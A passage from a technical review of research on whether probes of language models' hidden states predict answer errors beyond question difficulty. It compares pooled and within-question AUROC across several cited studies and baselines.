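| One attempt of up to 16,384 tokens succeeds | 0.83 | 0.85 | +0.026 (−0.054 to +0.167) |
| Attempts limited to 4,096 tokens usually succeed | 0.88 | 0.78 | −0.090 (−0.213 to +0.033) |

Neither result met the criterion. Bulut later tried windows from 128 to 2,048 tokens and found no clear gain in any of them.

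This is weak evidence that early signals add nothing. The main test had only 33 attempts, and its interval includes gains as large as 0.167. The estimates also seem unstable, because removing the official difficulty level from the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.83 to 0.91. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked every test attempt correctly, so no added signal could improve on it. The 15 summaries also discard most of the information in the hidden states, so a probe trained on the full states might have found more.

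### The pass rate of other attempts

Bulut tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut gave each solution a score equal to the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. This score doesn't use hidden states or the text of the problem or solution.

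The score based on difficulty alone had an AUROC of 0.873 (95% interval 0.870 to 0.876), even though its estimate of difficulty was very crude. Hugging Face's *Open R1* project, which produced the solutions, generated two for most problems and sometimes four. For 92% of the problems in Bulut's analysis, the pass rate used to estimate difficulty came from a single other attempt, so it was either 0 or 1.

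Bulut repeated the analysis on 64 GPQA-Diamond questions that Llama-3.3-70B had answered 256 times each. The AUROC was 0.917, so the effect is not limited to mathematics. Both this figure and the one for mathematics fall within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes on reasoning models. Difficulty could therefore explain those probes' scores, but the overlap does not show that the probes use it, because they were tested on different questions and were not given the results of other attempts.

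Within a question, the pass rate ranks every wrong answer above every correct one, because each answer's score is the fraction of the model's other attempts that are correct. Suppose a model gets a question right nine times out of ten. Each correct answer scores 8/9, since eight of the other nine are correct, while the wrong answer scores 1, since all nine others are correct. In general, if a model gets S of its k attempts right, a correct answer scores (S − 1)/(k − 1) and a wrong answer scores S/(k − 1), which is always higher. The within-question AUROC is therefore exactly 0.

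This happens because the score leaves out the answer's own result, which it must do because that result is the label it is meant to predict. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) proved a general version of this in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Removing a positive case from a dataset lowers the average of the rest, and removing a negative case raises it, so a predictor that outputs this average gets the worst possible AUROC, 0. A probe still deserves no credit for scoring 0.5, because a detector with no information about the particular answer would score the same. The pooled score hardly changes, because with 91,573 problems λ is close to zero.

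In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. They scored each of 80,036 attempts at programming tasks by how often the same model failed the same task on its other attempts, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.945. For the within-task comparison, they included every attempt in the failure rate, which gives all of a model's attempts at a task the same score and so an AUROC of exactly 0.5. In the datasets they examined, at most 0.07% of the pairs used to calculate pooled AUROC compared attempts by the same model at the same task.

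### One probe, two scores

Bulut's most direct evidence comes from computing both scores for the same probe. This required many answers to each question, so Bulut used a public collection in which R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, had answered each of 128 MATH problems 256 times. Bulut ran these answers through a four-bit version of the model to obtain their hidden states, trained probes with a method close to David's, and tested each probe only on problems it had not been trained on.

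Bulut calculated the pooled score from eight answers to each of the 128 problems. He calculated the within-question score from all 256 answers to each of the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong answers. These 22 problems account for 94% of all the wrong answers.

| Tokens into the reply | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
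| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

After four tokens, the pooled score was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. The within-question score, an average that gives more weight to problems with more wrong answers, was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Weighting by the number of pairs, as in the equation for the pooled score, gives 0.515, with an interval from 0.481 to 0.562. Neither within-question score differs clearly from chance, and the intervals rule out a large average effect for this probe.

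Many of the 256 replies to a problem may still be nearly identical after four tokens, so a probe would have little to tell them apart by. That can't explain the result after 512 tokens, when the replies have had plenty of room to diverge.

The pooled score fell quickly as the reply went on, and from 16 tokens onward it was no longer clearly above chance. Bulut suggests that the early hidden states still carry information about the prompt, and that this information fades from the latest token's state as the model writes. If so, David's probe and Bulut's copy of it mostly detected how hard the problem was. They did so imperfectly, since a problem's pass rate on the other 255 attempts scored 0.981 on the same pooled set.

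A probe trained on answers to many problems might rely on difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the particular attempt. Bulut looked for this signal in two further analyses, both devised after seeing the main results. One subtracted from each hidden state the average for its problem, which removes anything that all attempts at the problem share, and trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe was at chance after four tokens, reached 0.556 after 32 tokens (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. So some information about the attempt carries over from one problem to another, but not much.

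In the other analysis, Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. The average AUROC after four tokens was again no better than chance, but the probes for three problems scored 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. When Bulut shuffled the labels, the best of the 22 probes scored between 0.53 and 0.76. The two highest scores are therefore hard to attribute to luck, while the third is borderline.

These three problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong answers, so they barely affect the average. In the two problems with the highest scores, a typical wrong answer was four to six times shorter than a typical correct one, because the model sometimes answered without much reasoning. The probes may have detected that the model was about to skip its reasoning rather than that its answer would be wrong. The third problem is a better candidate for a signal about content because its right and wrong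 answers had similar lengths, but it had only 17 wrong answers, and its score dropped to 0.60 after 256 tokens.

Bulut's within-question results come from one model with 7 billion parameters and one kind of mathematics problem. The four-bit version is also an imperfect substitute for the original, since its most probable token matched the recorded one only 91% of the time. Bulut does not rule out that hidden states sometimes contain information about a particular attempt, and suggests results may differ in larger models, in other subjects, or at points where a model has just stated an intermediate answer.

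At least one probe, Kirin's, has done better. Applied 48 tokens into the reasoning, it ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs of answers to the same question (95% interval 64% to 83%), so the signal concerned the particular answer. But a classifier that used only the words of those 48 tokens did equally well, at 75%, so detecting the signal did not require the model's hidden states.

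## How much can be predicted without looking inside the model?

The pass rate of a model's other attempts predicts errors well without any hidden states, but computing it means running the model on the same question again. Some predictors don't need these extra runs. One kind uses only the text of the question, and another uses the hidden states of a different language model that is given the same question. If either predicts errors as well as a probe on the tested model's own hidden states, the probe's score is not evidence that it has found anything specific to that model.

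### Predicting errors from the text of the question

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) had LLaMA-3-8B answer factual questions and labelled each answer right or wrong. They trained a small neural network to predict the label from LLaMA's hidden state just before the answer. They trained a second network of the same design to predict the same label from the output of sBERT, a text encoder that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, and LLaMA has about 350 times as many.

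An encoder this small stores few facts and has no access to LLaMA, so its network can predict LLaMA's errors only from the kind of question being asked. Seo and colleagues call the resulting score the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

The table gives AUROCs for four sets of questions. ParaRel contains simple factual prompts built from templates, and Mintaka contains trivia questions written by crowdworkers. HotpotQA questions require two facts. In Explain, the model must describe a person, place or work. The rows marked "new domains" show results for both networks on subject areas absent from their training data.

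| Questions | Text encoder | Probe on LLaMA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new domains, no yes/no or numerical questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.18 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 |

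On ParaRel, the encoder, a tiny model with no access to LLaMA's hidden states, scores 0.826, close to the probe's 0.888. Taken alone, the probe's score could therefore overstate how much the hidden states reveal about LLaMA's errors.

Seo and colleagues trace the encoder's success to three shortcuts, one of which is incomplete answer keys. One ParaRel question is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If LLaMA answers "mathematics", the label is "wrong". When this happens often, a classifier can learn to predict an error for every question about someone's field of work, and it then gets credit for predicting gaps in the answer key.

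Another shortcut is the domain. LLaMA's accuracy in many of ParaRel's domains is close to 0% or 100%, so a classifier that recognises the domain can predict most of the labels. The last shortcut is the type of question. LLaMA got 73% of Mintaka's yes/no questions right but only 40% of its numerical ones, partly because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right.

Incomplete answer keys are a fault in the data, and a detector that relies on them would perform worse if someone corrected the keys. Differences between domains and question types are real differences in difficulty, so they are useful for routing questions but not for checking a particular answer.

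Seo and colleagues removed the domain shortcut from ParaRel by training the encoder and the probe on 15 domains and testing them on 16 others. The encoder's score fell to 0.576, not far above guessing, and the probe's fell to 0.703. The pattern was the same for LLaMA-3-70B, where the encoder's score fell from 0.860 to 0.533 and the probe's from 0.899 to 0.687.

Shortcuts may not explain the probe's whole drop, because new domains are a harder test for any trained classifier, including one that has learned something real about how LLaMA recalls facts in the old domains. Still, a much simpler score held up better. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average scored only 0.692 on the original ParaRel test but 0.731 on the new domains, higher than the probe. The change of topic may not have hurt it because an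 average of a few probabilities can carry little information about the topic.

### Can one AUROC be subtracted from another?

Seo and colleagues go a step further and subtract the encoder's score from the probe's. They treat the difference as the part of the score that comes from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. By this measure, self-awareness contributes 0.06 on the original ParaRel questions and 0.13 on the new domains. The calculation assumes that

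score from both sources ≈ score from the question + score from the model.

This can't be literally true of AUROCs, because a useless source scores 0.5, and two useless sources would add up to 1.0, a perfect score. It makes more sense to treat the difference as the gain from using LLaMA's hidden states instead of the question's text. Seo and colleagues also call it a "marginal contribution". But the gain is not a clean measure of self-awareness.

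The main difficulty is that information about the model can overlap with information about the question. Suppose LLaMA knows a lot of science and little history, and its hidden states encode whether it has the fact each question requires. That signal would be about LLaMA itself, but it would agree with the domain most of the time. Subtracting what can be predicted from the question alone attributes all of this overlap to the question, so a small difference does not show that the probe was using the domain.

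The error can also go the other way. A model with 8 billion parameters can extract information from a question that a small encoder misses, such as how many steps it takes to answer. Another large model could extract the same information, so it has nothing to do with self-awareness, but it still adds to the difference.

The result also depends heavily on the measure. For HotpotQA without comparison questions, the difference is 17.8 points of AUROC but only 0.28 points of accuracy (76.31% for the probe and 76.03% for the encoder). LLaMA got about 71% of these questions wrong, so a classifier that flagged everything would be about 71% accurate, which leaves less room for a difference to show. When Seo and colleagues also gave the probe LLaMA's token probabilities, the difference in accuracy was −0.56 points, which makes no sense as an amount of self-awareness.

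In the trivia results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, a question-only classifier usually beat the hidden-state direction, so subtraction would give negative values there too. Their classifier used a much larger encoder from OpenAI, with 3,072 numbers per question. But like Seo and colleagues' classifier, it did poorly on new subjects, where the direction mostly held up better.

A better way to measure what hidden states add is to train a predictor on everything available from outside the model, then include the hidden states and see how much the score improves. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, did this for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using cybersecurity questions. Their baseline, much stronger than a question-only one, combined the prompt with the answer's text and format, the model's token probabilities and its consistency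 across repeated samples.

| Task | Gain from hidden states, Qwen2.5-7B | Gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Name the catalogue entry that fits a description | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four gains are clearly above zero. Adding the full text of Llama's multiple-choice responses to the baseline reduced Llama's gain from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052), so part of what the hidden states seemed to add was visible in the response.

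The gains on the first task were tiny, but for Qwen there was little room for improvement. Li and colleagues labelled a response wrong if it named an entry that does not exist, and a predictor that saw only the names scored 0.983 for Qwen, so even a perfect detector could add less than 0.02. Hidden states on their own predicted errors better on this task than on the multiple-choice questions, but they added less. A probe's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it would add to information that is already available.

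### A control with the opposite result

Some researchers have concluded that the question itself hardly matters for these predictions. In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to predict whether a model would answer wrongly from its hidden states as it processed the question. To check that the networks were not just sorting questions into easy and hard ones, they repeated the experiment with the model's word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers it looks up for each token before its first layer. These embeddings contain the words of the question but none of the model's processing.

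Alnuhait and colleagues ran this control on Llama-2-7B with questions from MedMCQA, a dataset drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the classifier was 52.3% accurate with word embeddings and a little over 70% accurate with hidden states from a middle layer. They concluded that question difficulty does not contribute to their classifier's accuracy.

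This seems to contradict Seo and colleagues, whose encoder scored well above chance on every ordinary dataset they tried. Two differences between the studies probably explain most of the discrepancy.

In many of ParaRel's 31 domains, LLaMA is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so recognising a question's domain helps predict whether LLaMA will answer it correctly. MedMCQA's questions all come from one profession's exams, so recognising their broad subject or format helps much less. When Seo and colleagues removed these cues from ParaRel, their encoder also came close to chance, so on this point the two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest.

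The encodings also differ in quality. Seo and colleagues used an encoder trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences. Alnuhait and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in the input. Averaging discards word order, so "Which drug causes this disease?" and "Which disease causes this drug?" get the same encoding. It also weakens the signal from rare words that might mark a question as difficult.

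The near-chance score shows only that this classifier did not detect difficulty from averaged word embeddings, which are a weak encoding. Difficulty could still play a part, because a middle layer of Llama could represent how hard a question is far better than its word embeddings do, and a classifier reading that layer could rely on this. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes predicted the human difficulty of competition problems better than the words of the problems did, which makes this a real possibility.

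The control is also small, covering one model and one dataset with a few hundred test questions, so the true accuracy could easily be several points higher than 52.3%. Removing the last one, two or three tokens of the question raised the measured accuracy to about 55%, which is more likely to be noise than a real benefit of removing them.

### Using another model's hidden states

Another language model of similar size is the obvious choice for a better encoder. It can identify domain, format and difficulty about as well as the tested model, but it has no access to that model's internals.

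The probe has to be retrained on the second model. Alnuhait and colleagues moved classifiers between Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral without retraining them, and accuracy fell to between 48% and 52%. This drop would occur whether or not each model has its own error signal, because the 500th number in one model's hidden state has no particular relation to the 500th number in another's, so weights fitted to one are meaningless for the other.

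Outside models can do very well with fresh training. *Grounding Probes* detects unsupported answers by running the finished text through a separate "observer" model. Probes on several observers scored between 0.837 and 0.943 on question-answering data that they were not trained on. *Grounding Probes* does not include a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, so it does not show how much those states would have added.

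Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made that comparison for predictions made before the model answers. They tested three models of similar size (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K, a newer set of school word problems). To predict Llama's errors, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden states at the end of the question, and others on the hidden states of Gemma, Qwen and a large text encoder. They trained every probe on the same labels, which recorded whether Llama was right. If Llama's states contain information about its own success that the others lack, the probe trained on them should predict its errors most accurately.

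On the full test sets, probes on another model's states predicted a model's errors as well as probes on its own states for all three models in mathematics, and for Llama and Qwen on factual questions. Gemma's own states had an advantage of about 0.02 on each factual dataset. But they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, which suggests that they represent questions better in general, not that Gemma has unusual insight into itself.

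### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this test could miss private information. Any two of their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain a private signal of whether Gemma knows the answer. Since Gemma and Llama usually succeed on the same questions, the signal would also predict whether Llama will be right. Both models could then contain private information, and swapping one for the other would still make little difference to the score.

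They therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here, probes on the model's own states did better on all three factual datasets for all three models, but not in mathematics.

Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning that a model's own states close about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. On TriviaQA, for example, the best outside probe for Gemma had an AUROC of about 0.50 on these questions and Gemma's own probe had about 0.53, which closes roughly 7% of the distance to 1.0. The advantage is small in AUROC, as the next table shows. The table comes from a second run that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. Each figure is the AUROC from the model's own states minus that from the best other model, averaged over layers.

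| Model whose errors the probe predicts | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

Nine of the twelve factual differences are statistically significant, and the other three all come from Mintaka. Averaging over layers probably understates the advantage, because the early layers show none. When each probe uses its best layer, the advantage on factual questions ranges from 0.030 to 0.081 across the three smaller models.

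On GSM1K, other models' states did much better than the model's own at the best layer, by 0.09 to 0.145 for the smaller models. These figures are less reliable than the MATH ones because any two of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 GSM1K questions, compared with more than 2,500 MATH questions.

Both kinds of probe perform poorly on the disagreement questions, scoring mostly between 0.48 and 0.59, compared with typical scores of around 0.75 on the full factual sets. Most of the information that probes use to predict a model's factual errors is therefore shared with other models.

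Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions and tested them only on the disagreement questions. Training only on the disagreement questions would have made the comparison useless, because Llama is right on those questions exactly when Gemma is wrong. A probe on Gemma's states could learn to detect when Gemma is right and predict the opposite for Llama, scoring highly without any information about Llama.

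Their choice avoids this problem but creates a milder one in the other direction. A probe on Gemma's states that perfectly detected when Gemma is right would also be correct about Llama on 80% of factual questions, so training would favour it. On the questions where exactly one of the two models is right, all its predictions about Llama would be wrong, and its AUROC would be 0. Real probes are far less accurate, but any private signal they pick up from Gemma will also push their predictions about Llama in the wrong direction on these questions.

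Llama's advantage on the disagreement questions could thus come from useful information in Llama's states, misleading information in Gemma's, or both. In each case at least one model has information specific to itself, so the result is still evidence against the view that no such information exists. But the size of the advantage does not measure how much a model's own states reveal about it. Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the disagreement questions are harder. They reply that harder questions would hurt both probes equally, which is reasonable but does not address the possibility that one probe's predictions tend to be wrong on these questions.

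### Learning from many models' records

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested for private knowledge without probes. They fine-tuned (further trained) whole language models to predict whether a named model's answer to a question was correct. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects.

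Two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, first predicted each other's results as well as their own. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' results better than Llama did. Qwen also scores higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), and a model that knows the right answer can check the other's answer against it.

Xiao and colleagues then hid the answer to remove this advantage. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They take this as a sign that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. However, Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as either model. Two predictors that barely improve on a constant guess would score about the same whether or not one of them had private knowledge. The agreement between models that Ashuach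 and colleagues describe could also hide a difference between the two models' predictions.

The stronger result comes from what Xiao and colleagues call a generalized correctness model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together and compared it with separate copies, each trained on the record of one model. The total amount of training was the same. The general version was better for all eight models, by an average of 2.2 points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC.

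| Model whose answers the predictor judges | Trained on that model only | Trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini (not among the eight) | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not among the eight) | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The most telling result is in the third row, where Qwen3-8B predicts its own correctness better after training on the records of eight models than after training only on its own records. For Phi-3-mini, a predictor trained without the model's answers beat one trained on them. Most of what the predictor learns must therefore be common to all the models.

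These predictors see the answer, so they do more than estimate difficulty. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect by giving the predictor the question alone, then the question and the letter the model chose, and finally the full response. Adding the letter raised the general predictor's accuracy by 7 points and the single-model predictors' by 4. Adding the full response raised accuracy further, partly because a model's phrasing gives some indication of whether its answer is right. So a reader who knows the subject can judge a particular answer to some extent without access to the model's internals.

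Predictors that read the text can be hard for a probe to beat. Kirin similarly reports that, across questions, hidden states from early in a model's reasoning did not beat every predictor that used the visible text. However, one of those predictors, a fine-tuned language model, was sensitive to how responses were labelled. Its AUROC was only 0.523 when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last.

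### Knowledge that differs between models

A probe that outperforms a text encoder may only be estimating question difficulty better. Another language model is a stronger baseline because it can make that better estimate too. If a probe on the model's own states still outperforms it, as happened on factual questions where models disagreed, general difficulty can't fully explain the result, and something that differs between the models must contribute.

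Llama and Gemma differ in which facts they have learned. If Llama's training data included many pages about Palau and Gemma's included few, a probe on Llama's states could detect that Llama has learned the capital, which Gemma's states would not reveal. This would be private information about Llama, but it would show whether Llama encodes the fact, not whether a given answer is false.

Ashuach and colleagues' results fit this account. The advantage of a model's own states appears from about the tenth to fifteenth layer and grows in later ones. The researchers connect this pattern to the recall of facts. The advantage is absent in mathematics, where success depends less on having a particular fact and more on the structure of the problem, which any competent model can detect.

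They also reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed after the words "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the model's hidden states for these texts. The new probes kept 54% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA, but did no better than chance on GSM1K. Much of the ability to predict factual errors therefore comes from what the question is about. This experiment used the full test sets, so it does not directly show what produces the small advantage on the disagreement questions.

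Even if the model's own states at the end of the question predicted its accuracy much better than outside information did, that result could not separate the model's knowledge from the falsity of a particular answer. A probe on those states that recovered Llama's exact pass rate on every question would still give "Koror" and "Ngerulmud" the same score as answers to a question about the capital of Palau, although only "Ngerulmud" is correct.

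## What remains when answers to the same question are compared?

A probe that reads the model's reasoning or its answer could in principle tell the answer "Koror" from "Ngerulmud", and comparing answers to the same question tests whether it does. Bulut's probes scored close to chance on this test during the first 512 tokens of mathematical reasoning. Probes that read finished reasoning or a finished answer have done better, though simple measures such as answer frequency often do as well.

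### Choosing among sampled answers

Orgad and colleagues ran an early version of this test. They sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one a probe scored highest. The probe read the last token of the answer itself, such as the end of "Hartford" in a longer sentence. If the probe measured only question difficulty, the selected answers would be no better than random.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with a random pick, a majority vote (the most common answer) and the probe's pick.

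| Model | Trivia: random | Trivia: majority | Trivia: probe | Word problems: random | Word problems: majority | Word problems: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 54 | 65 | 62 | 36 | 49 | 60 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 64 | 67 | 71 | 52 | 57 | 70 |
| Llama3-8b | 58 | 68 | 68 | 47 | 62 | 70 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 67 | 71 | 73 | 87 | 91 | 91 |

The probe beat random choice in all eight comparisons, so it must respond to something that differs between answers to the same question. Its advantage over a majority vote is less consistent. On trivia, the probe scored between 3 points lower and 4 points higher than the vote. On word problems, it scored 8 to 13 points higher for three models and no higher for the fourth.

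Some of the probe's advantage over majority voting comes from avoiding refusals, which doesn't require detecting truth. When Mistral-7b-instruct refused to answer a trivia question in at least half of its samples, the refusal won the vote, so the majority answer was never right. The probe's pick was right on 28% of these questions, but a rule that skipped refusals would also have beaten the vote.

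The probe also did worse than majority voting on some easy questions. On trivia questions that Mistral-7b-instruct usually but not always answered correctly, majority voting chose the right answer 99% of the time and the probe 89%.

### Scores within a question

Selection accuracy depends on how many correct answers are in the pool, so a within-question AUROC measures the ranking more directly. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed this AUROC for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each set, ten times per question.

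Xi and colleagues trained their linear probe on TriviaQA alone. It read the last token before the final answer, after the model had written its reasoning. Two attempts at a question usually contain different reasoning by that point, so the probe can score them differently. The researchers compared the probe with answer frequency, the share of a question's ten answers that agree with the one being scored. The within-question scores below cover only questions with both right and wrong answers.

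| Model and questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
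| Ministral, NQ-open | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

The probe's eight within-question scores are all above chance, but they are 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the pooled scores. Averaged over about 1,000 questions per model, the probe scored 0.650 for Qwen (95% interval 0.631 to 0.669) and 0.637 for Ministral (0.618 to 0.655). Answer frequency scored 0.637 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral. The confidence the models stated in words scored lower than either, at 0.596 and 0.544.

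The probe therefore picks up something about the particular answer, but the effect is modest. For Qwen, it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong answer to the same question about 65% of the time, compared with 95% when TriviaQA answers are pooled across questions.

The probe matches answer frequency with one attempt instead of ten, which makes it useful in practice. But both may depend on how strongly the model favours one answer. If it strongly favours an answer, it will repeat that answer often, and a single hidden state may also show how strongly the answer is favoured.

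The probe is of limited use for choosing among answers to the same question because it ranks them only weakly. Picking the answer with the highest probe score raised Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA from 72.9% to 77.2%, but across the experiments this method did about as well as majority voting. Both fell far short of a perfect selector, which would pick a correct answer whenever the model had sampled one.

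Xi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen to state the probe's score as its confidence. With 16 answers per TriviaQA question, the answer with the highest stated confidence was right 77.8% of the time, and the majority answer was right 78.6% of the time. Weighting each vote by confidence gave 79.1%, about half a point more than majority voting. Choosing a correct answer whenever the 16 included one would have given 87.2%.

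### Which answer comes first

A within-question signal can come from how an attempt unfolds, as in the 74% result from Kirin described earlier. That result comes from Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times on each token. The probe combined hidden states from three layers on all four passes, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles that gave facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

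Kirin first tested what the hidden states added to a baseline across questions. The baseline combined the log-probabilities of the 48 tokens with six facts about the puzzle, including the prompt's length and the number of rule applications in the proof.

| Predictor | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | 0.530 |
| Log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
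| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states added 0.153 over the log-probabilities alone, but only 0.053 once the baseline also included the question features. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109. This result is borderline, because whether the interval includes zero depends on how the software broke ties when dividing the questions into groups for cross-validation. Over 31 random ways of breaking ties, the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

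The evidence for a signal is clearer when answers to the same question are compared. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of the 73 test pairs, while the log-probabilities and question features did so in only 52%. Kirin then scored every answer with a probe that had not been trained on that answer's question, which gave 237 pairs. The probe ranked 71% of these correctly, with an interval from 65% to 77%.

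The signal seems to be related to how early the model gives its answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the model gave its final answer earlier in the wrong attempt than in the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. In nearly every case, the answer came after the 48 tokens that the probe read, so the probe was not simply reading the answer. Kirin suggests that the model may have been hurrying towards a wrong answer.

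If so, the probe predicts which attempt will be hasty rather than which conclusion is false. Always choosing the later answer would get 78% of the pairs right, more than the probe, but would require both answers to be complete. The timing analysis came after the main result, and 52 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate signal unrelated to timing.

Results elsewhere are inconclusive. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. The order in which answers appeared hardly separated right from wrong on GSM8K, so a probe that tracked timing would probably do poorly there. On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe ranked 57% of 102 logic pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%.

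### Finished programs

Computer code allows a test that largely removes the effects of timing and length. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with a partly masked text and fill it in over several steps. They can revise many positions at once, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token at a time.

To train a probe, Miglani and colleagues sampled several programs for each problem and, like Bulut, subtracted the problem's average hidden state from each program's hidden state. The probe's direction was the difference between the average for programs that passed their tests and the average for programs that failed. They then tested the direction on other problems, comparing only programs written for the same problem.

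| Model | Problems | Probe | Best confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B (diffusion) | 19 | 0.842 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (ordinary) | 56 | 0.677 | 0.703 |

These are within-problem AUROCs. The confidence measure was the average entropy of token predictions for DiffuCoder (lower entropy means the probability is concentrated on fewer tokens) and the log-probability of the program for Qwen2.5-Coder. In both models, confidence performed about as well as the probe. The probe's scores are probably somewhat too high, because Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same results they report. The DiffuCoder scores are also imprecise, because they come from only 19 problems.

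Bulut's probe of this kind reached only 0.556. The difference may come from the tasks or models, but timing probably matters too, because Bulut's probes read the start of the reasoning while these probes read the whole finished program. Zhou and colleagues' certainty scores likewise carried a within-question signal only late in a reply.

Miglani and colleagues also made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=". Some altered programs still passed their tests and others failed. The researchers matched the two groups by type of change, so a probe could not rely on large differences in length or style. The DiffuCoder probe scored 0.670 on 392 altered programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another.

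These results are some of the most direct evidence for a signal about the content of an answer. The signal could still reflect plausibility rather than correctness, because a change that breaks a program may also produce code that programmers rarely write.

Shifting DiffuCoder's hidden states along the probe's direction towards "passing" lowered the share of its programs that passed from 43.3% to 38.8%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 29.8%. A direction can therefore separate passing programs from failing ones without providing a way to repair the failing ones.

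### Grouping questions by difficulty

When a dataset has only one answer per question, researchers can't compare answers to the same question. Instead, they often divide the questions into difficulty groups, or strata, and test the detector within each group.

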